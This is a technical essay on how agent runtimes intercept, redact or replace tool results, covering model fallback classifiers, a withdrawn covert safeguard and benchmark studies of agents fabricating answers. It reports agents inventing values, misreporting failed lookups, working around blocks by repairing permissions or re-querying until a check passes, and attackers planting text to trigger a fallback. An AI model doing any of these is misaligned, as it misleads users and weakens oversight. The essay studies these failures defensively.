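A runtime that caches tool results needs a similar rule. Suppose a guardrail flags a supplier's record, and the runtime serves the previous version for ten minutes. If it then accepts whatever the database returns, an attacker who changed the record only has to wait. It would be safer to keep the record out of use until a person confirms the change, even though this delays payment to a supplier that really has changed banks.

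### Redaction labels and altered actions

Redaction is the most common kind of substitution in agent products. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual of a Python toolkit for agents, gives a practical reason to redact instead of blocking. If an agent has repeated a password in otherwise good work, blocking the answer loses the work. The toolkit's built-in detectors replace what they remove with a label such as `[redacted:email]`, which shows the reader that something is missing and what type of thing it was. Developers can use `***` instead, which is still recognisable as a redaction but doesn't show the type.

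A label doesn't help if something needs the removed text to work. Pydantic's example is the command `git clone git@github.com:pydantic/pydantic-ai.git`, which downloads a project. Part of it looks like an email address, so the detector replaces that part and the command no longer runs. Similarly, the card-number detector relies partly on a checksum that about one in ten random digit strings would pass, so an ordinary list of long numbers can lose an entry. A label that names the type can then mislead the agent into treating an order number as a credit card number. A model may also fill such a gap with an invented value, as researchers have measured.

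Redaction does not always keep a secret out of later steps. In Pydantic's toolkit, several guardrails can check a prompt in turn. If the first redacts a password and a later one blocks the whole prompt, the password stays in the stored conversation. Pydantic suggests putting the redacting guardrail last when this matters, but the earlier guardrails then receive the password.

Pydantic's toolkit can also change the arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, and this substitution is harder to notice. Suppose the agent asks to pay 12,000 euros and a guardrail lowers the amount to a limit of 10,000. The tool pays 10,000, but the message history keeps the agent's original arguments. Unless the tool's result includes the amount, the agent will probably report that the supplier has received 12,000 euros. The developer can prevent this by including the bank's confirmed amount in every payment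 result.

A flaw in Linux in 2000 shows what can happen when a program isn't told that its request only partly succeeded. Sendmail started with full administrator rights and gave them up before doing work for ordinary users. A local user could remove the permission sendmail needed to give up those rights completely. The system then carried out only part of sendmail's request but reported success, so sendmail continued and the user could get the administrator rights back. Sendmail's developers added a test in which the program tries to regain its rights after giving them up, and quits if it succeeds. An agent that revokes a former employee's access should likewise check the access list afterwards, because a success message does not prove that the access is gone.

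### A weaker model in place of a refusal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate AI classifiers that look for risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic argued that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal", especially as the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the older model.

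The safety argument broadly resembles the one for Simplex. The weaker model's abilities limit how much harm the answer can do, whatever the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus. But nobody has verified Opus the way engineers verify a simple controller. Opus also has its own safety checks and may refuse the request too.

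What people learn about the switch depends on where they use the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on. Otherwise, they get a refusal as a successful HTTP 200 response, usually with the policy area that triggered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates will not detect these refusals.

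| Setting | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or developer is told |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps, switching on (default) | An Opus model answers | A notice and the name of the model |
| Anthropic's apps, switching off | The conversation pauses | The user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model |
| Programming interface, no fallback (default) | The request gets no answer | A refusal status, usually with a category |
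| Programming interface, fallback on | Another model answers in the same call | The model's name, a marker at the handover and a list of attempts |
| Later turns after a fallback | The fallback model may answer directly | The model's name and the list, but no marker |

The last row matters most for agents, which take many turns. For about an hour after a fallback, the interface may send later turns in that conversation straight to the weaker model. A program that checks only for the handover marker will count one substituted turn when there may have been 40. Streaming responses, which deliver text as the model writes it, had a similar gap at first. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from launch day, describes a retry before any output as "invisible" in the stream, although the usage record at the end still listed it. According to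 Anthropic's current documentation, the marker now comes first in such a stream.

Bricken and colleagues explain that fallback also applies to each agent separately, so if one of several agents in a session triggers a classifier, only that agent moves to the weaker model. The other agents may rely on its work as if nothing had changed. Developers can name up to three fallback models, and Anthropic suggests this for teams that want to use a model they have already tested for their application. For an agent, naming a tested model is a more useful precaution than accepting whatever model Anthropic currently recommends, because the agent's prompts and tools may work badly with an untested model.

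The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so they can flag a request because of text the user never wrote. An attacker might therefore plant a passage about malware in an invoice to switch an agent to a weaker model. This is less harmful than making a guardrail fail open, but it might help an attacker whose next attack works better on that model.

The UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing models also has to account for substitution. According to the institute's *Fallbacks*, the tool can turn on Anthropic's fallback and records which model produced each response. Without that record, researchers might credit Fable with answers that Opus wrote.

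### The hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, for requests about building advanced AI models. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. The user would not be told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

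Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Goldman, their main complaint was that users should be able to expect a tool either to do what they ask or to notify them that it won't. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests in this area now go to an Opus model with the same notice as the others.

Anthropic has made the clearest published case for an unmarked substitute in an AI product. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false alarms, so the company could release the model sooner. In the same statement, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff".

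The argument about probing is sound but incomplete. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But a hidden safeguard makes each false alarm worse, because the person affected doesn't know there is anything to report. Someone whose training code runs slowly after they follow Fable's advice would look for the fault in the code, the data or the hardware. An agent given the same advice might build on it for hours, with nothing in its conversation to suggest trying another model.

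## How agents reason from withheld or replaced results

An unmarked substitute would do little harm if agents noticed that it wasn't a genuine result. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents notice bad results. They made tools return server errors, truncated files and corrupted values, but didn't test guardrail interceptions.

The findings partly carry over to guardrails, because a model that receives `"data": null` has the same input to reason from whether a guardrail or a broken database returned it. But many of the tests gave agents credit for finding the missing information elsewhere, which could count as circumvention if a guardrail had withheld it. Some of the bad values were also easy to spot. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) required every injected error to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price. Last month's bank details look normal,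 so such tests may understate how often agents would accept them.

Models usually report a tool's result accurately when the tool works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models tool results that contradicted what they had probably memorised. On the tasks that needed a tool, the models added invented details to between 0.13% and 2.42% of answers. The much higher rates of invention below are therefore mostly a reaction to the bad result rather than a constant habit.

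### When the status says "ok"

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does after a lookup fails. Its 1,024 questions cover 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each requires one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model has to call the tool, which always returns something unusable. Repeating the call brings the same reply, so the correct answer is always that the lookup failed.

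The questions cover eight types of failure, with 128 questions for each. Server errors and timeouts return `status: error`. The other six types return `status: ok`, but the data is redacted, corrupted, out of date, empty, cut off or missing the field needed to answer the question.

A larger model then gave each response one of four labels. Suppose the tool returns the balance as `#Zx!!`.

| Label | What the agent might answer |
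|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so the balance is unavailable |
| Unfaithful refusal | It isn't able to access balances (the tool exists to do exactly that) |
| Hedged | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! |

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Their main results cover 688 of the questions. They excluded the other 336 because those asked for something the tool's description didn't cover, so the model could have truthfully refused on those grounds. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest responses 14.10% of the time with a prompt of the kind a company might use, which told it to base its answer on the tool's value. With a neutral prompt that lacked this instruction, 10.17% of its responses were dishonest.

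| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, company-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A reply without the needed field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
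| A server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each percentage comes from 86 responses. The 172 signalled failures produced no dishonest answers. The true rate could still be nearly 2%, but the gap between that and 45.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

How much of the gap the status field explains is less clear, because a "[REDACTED]" reply differs from a server error both in its status and in having text where the answer belongs. The closest like-for-like comparison, between a reply with no data and an error, shows a difference of only 8.1% against 0.0%. Sethi and colleagues note that the worst results came from replies with something in the answer field, and that the best results among unsignalled replies came from those that visibly lacked a value.

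### What counts as fabrication after a redaction

The 45.3% dishonest rate includes both answers that invent a balance and answers like "The balance is [REDACTED]", which also count as fabrication. The second kind is unhelpful and presents a placeholder as a balance, but few readers would mistake it for one, so an invented balance is much worse.

In some products, the agent should repeat the placeholder. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design that replaces each name or phone number with a numbered label such as [PERSON_1]. The model can write a letter to [PERSON_1] without knowing who that is, and the service can then restore the real values in the model's answer.

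Sethi also always asks for the missing value. A guardrail more often removes something the agent doesn't need, like the passport number on an invoice, so the agent has little reason to mention the gap, let alone fill it. The experiment matches the bank-details lookup much more closely, because there the agent makes the call to get the account number that is redacted.

### Naming a failure state

Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure. When they tested three of these prompts, the dishonest rate was 12.06% with the smolagents prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's, which has the firmest requirement for a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test procedure, so they aren't strictly comparable with the smolagents figure.

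The most effective remedy was an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before the answer. It listed what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results and redacted placeholders. This instruction cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Responses improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure state to report, left the rate at 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need an approved alternative to answering.

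The instruction also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. On the half of the systems held back for the final test, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Software can also read the status line and could stop a payment whenever the status is FAILED. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time.

Several limits apply:

- Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the figures don't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.
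- The instruction names the same kinds of failure that the benchmark contains. It might work less well on a kind it doesn't list, and it can't help with a substitute that looks valid.
- The main results come from one model, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family. One person checked the judge's labels on a sample of 30.
- The tools were simple stand-ins, and the agent had nowhere else to look for the answer.

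### One fault, three payloads

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents in a richer environment, with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 2,100 runs, the researchers set one tool to fail in one of nine ways, and another model compared the final answer with the correct one.

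The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of these runs and admitted failure, or gave no result, in 37.1%. In the remaining 17.3% they fabricated, which Kaynar and colleagues define as stating something wrong or unsupported as fact. In one example, an agent received only half the rows of a sales file, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750.

The nine faults differ in many ways besides what the agent reads, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison in which the same tool failed at the same point and only the payload changed. They did 324 runs with each payload.

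| What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the best evidence so far that the content of a replacement affects whether an agent fabricates, because nothing else varied. Partial data is clearly worse than a denial or an empty result. The evidence that a denial is better than an empty result is weak, since the difference is about 12 runs out of 324 and could be chance.

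Agents admitted failure about equally often whichever payload they received. Those that received a denial gave more correct answers, presumably because they knew to take the second route. This is useful after a breakdown, but if a guardrail had withheld the data on purpose, some of those correct answers would be leaks. In a separate test, the researchers let agents repair the file permissions that had locked them out, and DeepSeek's correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Such repairs would not count as recovery if a company had set the permissions deliberately.

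The 16.0% after a denial is consistent with the 0.0% that Sethi and colleagues found after an error, because Kaynar's agents had other files and tables from which to assemble a wrong answer, while Sethi's had nothing. The model matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B fabricated after 33% of denials and DeepSeek after none.

### Why agents that fabricate seldom retry

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often after few attempts at a broken tool than as a last resort after many. When a fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call no more than once fabricated in 20.7% of runs. Those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%.

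Most agents that fabricated had not noticed a problem. If an agent receives only half a file, the read still looks successful to it, so it has no reason to read the file again. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call no more than once.

Forcing agents to retry would not necessarily make them honest. Agents that retry have mostly already recognised a failure, and only 55 runs involved repeated calls to a tool with bad data, too few to show whether a second look helps. Retrying might backfire when the runtime substitutes a result. An agent that doubted last month's bank details and looked them up again would receive the same details, and could take the match as confirmation.

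Written reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result has been withheld or replaced. When agents acted without first writing out a chain of thought, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed almost level at 45.5%. The agents gave false answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure. When they received partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. A developer who switches reasoning off to save time or money may lose this protection.

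Instructing the agent never to invent data reduced fabrication only when the failure was visible to it. The instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when permissions were denied, but made no useful difference when the tool returned partial data (38% without it and 40% with it), because an agent that adds up half a table treats the total as a faithful report of what the tool returned.

### What a monitor caught and missed

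Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor built on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. It also checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code. The code flags the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output, and it recalculates totals and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. The agent can revise a flagged answer once.

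An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. The version with code did much better, reducing fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raising correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku was the exception. It fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

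The monitor was least useful against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because only an error triggers it and a truncated file doesn't produce one. The code check didn't help either, because a total of half the rows matches the half that the agent received.

A well-formed substitute would get past this kind of check for the same reason. If the runtime returns last month's account number, the check accepts it because the number is in a tool's output. The check could catch an account number that the agent made up after reading "[REDACTED]", but to catch the old number, the monitor would also need the runtime's record of what it replaced.

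### Empty results

Real commercial services also return misleading empty results, and *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents treat them. One service searches for people by department but accepts only certain terms, and its description gives just one as an example. If an agent searches for "engineering", which is not an accepted term, the service reports success and returns no one.

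Of 192 complete conversations with twelve models from eight families, 94 ended on an empty result. In 41% of those 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. In another 12%, it gave an invented figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies. One model produced most of these figures. The agents made no false claims of absence when the service returned real data, so the empty results were the cause.

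Agents in 11 of the 94 conversations tried other search terms, such as "security" and "infosec", but none found one that the service accepted. One agent removed the department filter and received more than 42 million records. A retry after a guardrail interception would be even less likely to work, because the guardrail would probably intercept the true result again.

Most of the agents in *SilentProbe* hedged their answers, whereas Sethi and colleagues found only one hedge in 5,111 responses. The difference in tasks probably explains this. An agent can easily say that a search found nothing and may have been incomplete, but it is odd to report a balance and add that the figure may not be a balance. Li and colleagues see little value in hedging, since it leaves the problem to a user who knows less than the agent. They disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used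 to reach the services.

Estimates of the risk from empty results vary widely. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models with tool replies that were empty, nearly empty, null or malformed, all with a success code. In 56.6% of valid responses, the agents treated the reply as a real result. Singh counts "no transactions found" as fabrication, which is strict, since an empty list from a working tool does mean that there were no transactions. Sethi's 8.1% comes from questions about particular accounts, where a missing balance is itself suspicious.

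The supplier lookup is closer to the studies with the higher figures, because a new supplier may really have no bank details on file. Singh also found that adding a line about privacy and data security to the prompt raised the share of responses that blamed an invented policy from 0.25% to 3.95%. In an agent with real guardrails, users would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a true report of an interception.

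### Wrong values in later tool calls

An agent can do more damage by acting on a false value than by reporting it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *PlanBench-XL*, a benchmark with 1,665 tools and 327 retail tasks, each needing at least five tool calls. They replaced some of the tools the agent needed with ones that return an error message (an explicit failure), return a wrong value (an implicit failure) or do something related but different. They always left at least one working route to the answer.

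In tests of four models, agents never used the error message from an explicit failure as an input to a later call. After implicit failures, they passed on the wrong value in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The wrong values weren't always plausible; one example given is a refund status of "tuna". All four models also had their lowest accuracy with implicit failures.

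Even after receiving explicit errors, some agents kept searching for tools that would use the value they had failed to get, instead of looking for another approach.

Failed runs also ended differently across models. Under these disruptions, GPT-5.4 openly gave up in 80.6% of its failed runs, although the prompt said that every task could be solved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong values in 65.9% and 71.7% of theirs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly kept searching until the run ended. Admitting failure is better for the user than giving a false answer, but GPT-5.4 had often already used wrong values in earlier calls, and an honest final report would not reverse a payment made in one of those calls.

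Two smaller pieces of evidence are consistent with this. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed four parts of the tool-calling process in seven models and found that altered tool output caused the most trouble. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited an agent that uses biology databases. The agent generally told the user about failed logins and unavailable services, but often didn't say when the software had cut results short.

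### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models do somewhat better, but mainly when something in the result looks wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In two of their conditions, a tool fails only once, so a single retry can fix it. The tool returns an error message in one and a corrupted value in the other. The table shows how many tasks three of the models completed, and how warning them about tool failures in the prompt changed their results for corrupted values.

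| Model | Error message | Corrupted value | Corrupted value, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40.50% | 6.25% | 7.50% |

The warning helped the larger models a great deal but barely helped the small one. Without it, the larger models handled corrupted values no better than the small one did. The stronger models could evidently recognise many of the bad values but didn't check for them unless warned. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only about 5 points in recovering from failures.

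The other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more honest. In Sethi's study, three further models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) showed the same pattern as the main model, and the smaller models were dishonest more often. In Kaynar's study, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19.0%, although it got almost as many answers right as DeepSeek. When given partial data, even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of runs.

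Newer models than these are already in use, and they may well be better at spotting a negative price or a refund status of "tuna". But no model, however capable, can tell from a valid account number alone that the runtime took it from last month's records. In *SilentProbe*, the models failed to guess an accepted department term in all 88 attempts because the description didn't contain the information they needed. Adding the full list of terms to the tool's definition eliminated the failures.

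### The invoice substitutes in order of risk

The table ranks the possible replacements for the intercepted bank details by the risk that neither the agent nor the people who rely on it will notice if the replacement is false or incomplete. No study tested this case, so the order is inferred from the nearest results. The second row adds a replacement not considered before, for a supplier with several accounts.

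| Risk | What the agent receives | Nearest measured result | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Last month's details, unmarked | Agents reused wrong values in 42.2% of cases (Liu and colleagues) | Agents would accept the details almost every time, because they look normal |
| 2 | A list of accounts without the flagged one | Fabrication in 35.2% of runs with partial data (Kaynar and colleagues) | A missing account misleads an agent much as missing rows do |
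| 3 | An empty list | Fabrication in 19.8% of runs (Kaynar and colleagues); false claims of absence in 41% (Li and colleagues) | Agents would read an empty supplier record as they read these empty results |
| 4 | "[REDACTED]" with status "ok" | Dishonest answers in 45.3% of cases (Sethi and colleagues) | People or the payment tool would catch most of the resulting errors |
| 5 (lowest) | A refusal notice with an error status | Dishonest answers in 0.0% of cases (Sethi and colleagues); fabrication in 16.0% (Kaynar and colleagues) | Agents treat a guardrail's notice like a tool's error message |

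An agent that pays last month's account is using exactly what the tool appeared to return, so it isn't fabricating in the usual sense. The false value comes from the runtime, so prompting the agent to be honest can't prevent the error, and neither can a monitor that compares answers with tool results. The old details are sometimes correct, but they top the list because nobody would notice when they were wrong. A visible quality flag, as in industrial data, might lower their ranking, but none of these studies tested one.

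The ranking of "[REDACTED]" is the most debatable. It produced the highest dishonest rate in Sethi's experiment, so it would rank first if every dishonest answer counted equally. It ranks lower here because a payment tool would reject the placeholder itself and, if it verifies check digits, most invented account numbers. However, the tool would not catch the error if the agent looked for the number elsewhere and copied a real one from a forged invoice.

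Developers may be able to reduce the risk of redaction with little effort by changing the status returned with the redacted result. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. They predict that this would make answers more honest, but have not tested it. For the bank-details lookup, the runtime would report an error whenever the guardrail removed the account number, and keep the "ok" for records that had lost only details the payment doesn't need.

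## Whether telling the agent it was blocked is enough

After blocking an action, many runtimes send the agent a refusal notice and let it continue its task, as the mandatory-results model permits. This works only if the agent acts on the notice, and in experiments from 2026 only some agents did.

### Denials in Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the runtime pauses and asks the user.

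False alarms are one reason for this design. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. After a refusal, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt, and the session continues.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code now give Claude the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions instead of a written explanation. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code still denies the action but labels this guard fault differently on the user's screen. A user who disagrees with a denial can mark the action for retry, and Claude Code then sends the model a message permitting the retry.

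Anthropic has also changed how unattended runs handle blocked actions. In the original design, a run ended when it reached either limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. An invoice agent built this way could finish an overnight run with several payments blocked, which is safe only if the agent or the runtime reports them.

Asking a person doesn't reliably stop dangerous commands either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who sees a prompt only after three denials may pay more attention, but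 the study didn't test that.

Cursor's Auto-review mode uses a similar design, except that its classifier sends the agent an explanation. Cursor reports that the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

### Corrective feedback and a human alert

A guardrail can also help the agent correct a call. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 tasks in areas such as email, finance and customer service. Its guardrails inspect each proposed tool call and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. The agent can revise and retry the call up to a set limit. If the problem remains after that, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full exchange.

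The guardrails recovered only 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They outperformed a defence based on system-prompt instructions by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

These guardrails mostly looked for invalid arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. More detailed feedback is better for such mistakes because it helps the agent correct them. But when a guardrail blocks a payment as suspected fraud, the same detail could help the agent find a version of the payment that passes the check. The recovery figure is therefore evidence for giving feedback on faulty calls, but only weak evidence for giving it on forbidden ones.

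### Five ways for a search tool to refuse

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured whether agents obey a refusal when they could answer anyway. They took 557 questions that an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, then hid the articles containing the answers. An ordinary search tool would still return its best matches, which are now irrelevant. They replaced these matches with a refusal and counted how often each agent abstained by answering "unknown" or something equivalent.

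They compared five wordings:

- **Bare token.** The tool returns only `NULL_RESULT`.
- **Empty list.** The tool reports no matches.
- **Explanation.** The token comes with a statement that the search found nothing reliable and that the index may lack the information.
- **Directive.** The explanation comes with advice to try another query or answer "unknown".
- **Soft warning.** The tool returns the irrelevant passages as usual, below a warning of low confidence.

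The table shows abstention for six of the seven agents, averaged over the two question sets. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested in only some of the conditions. In the last column, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, and the system prompt instructed the agent to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence.

| Agent | Irrelevant passages | Explained refusal | Refusal with directive | System-prompt instruction |
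|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | Not run |

The explained refusal raised the first three agents' average abstention rate from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. A bare token raised abstention almost as much, to 79.5%, and an empty list had a similar effect. The soft warning raised it only to 29.2%. Removing the passages evidently mattered more than explaining why they were blocked.

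Search-R1 is a small model whose training rewarded correct answers and never rewarded "unknown". After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning mentioned a finding it had never received.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ignored the refusal for a different reason, which is that they could often answer correctly from memory. After an explained refusal, they did so on 39% of the questions and answered wrongly on about 43%. The system prompt instruction had more effect, but it raised their abstention to only 17.3% on average. The researchers didn't test these two models with the refusal and the instruction together.

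### Public facts and private records

This seems to conflict with the finding by Sethi and colleagues that an error status almost eliminated dishonest answers. The types of question probably explain the difference. A model couldn't have memorised the balance of a fictional account, so it had no better option than to admit the failure. A large model has a real chance of answering a question about Wikipedia correctly from memory, and doing so isn't always unreasonable if the user only wants the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues list private data among the cases their test may not represent.

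A supplier's account number is normally private, so the invoice agent's case is closer to that of the fictional accounts. But a guardrail that withholds a news article about a politician's illness can't remove what the model learned about the illness in training. A refusal also leaves the earlier conversation intact. If the invoice prints an account number, the agent still has that number after the runtime withholds the one in the supplier's record.

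Developers who need an agent to rely only on its tools should put that rule in both the system prompt and the refusal, because neither was enough alone for the strongest models in this study.

### SilentGuard's check

A runtime can also withhold the doubtful value and refuse to accept an answer based on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a system that does this. It looks for services that ignore part of a request and return a plausible but wrong result with a success code.

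Suppose a company has 100 invoices from one supplier and 12 of them are overdue. The agent asks how many are overdue, and the service ignores that condition and returns 100. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, so SilentGuard asks the service two more questions and tests whether the three counts agree:

N(A ∧ B) + N(A ∧ ¬B) = N(A)

N is the count the service returns, A is "from this supplier" and B is "overdue". A working service returns 12, 88 and 100, and 12 + 88 = 100. The faulty service returns 100 each time, and 100 + 100 ≠ 100. For longer requests, SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition.

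The harness, which is the part of the runtime that executes tool calls, then follows a fixed procedure:

1. If the result passes every check, release it.
2. If it fails, send the same call again and release the new result if that passes.
3. If the second result also fails, withhold the value if the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less. Otherwise, release the value with a warning.

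SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a check learned from examples as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct results on which the check held. A learned check would need at least 98 such results before it could withhold anything, and none in the tests had that many. SilentGuard sets the false-alarm rate of the count identity to zero, because the identity holds on any service that applies its conditions correctly.

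After withholding a count, the harness accepts only an answer backed by a count that passed. It rejects other answers twice, then reports that the count cannot be determined.

### Warning about a value and removing it

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on questions about 400 synthetic records, which no model could have memorised. The server returned the same wrong count every time the agent asked.

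| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | Reported as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Showed the count with a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warned, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withheld the count and accepted only checked answers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The agents had noticed the warning but reported the number anyway. With an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. Permission to abstain helped a great deal, as the named failure state did in Sethi's experiment, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Permission without a warning made almost no difference, because the agents had no evidence that anything was wrong.

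Another version of the harness accepted only checked answers but left the failed count visible. It produced 8.8% wrong answers on average, and 24.8% for one model. In about half of these cases, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question. Removing the failed count prevented most of this.

Newer models varied too. With a warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 11.3% of runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 63.2%. With the full system, each gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of runs.

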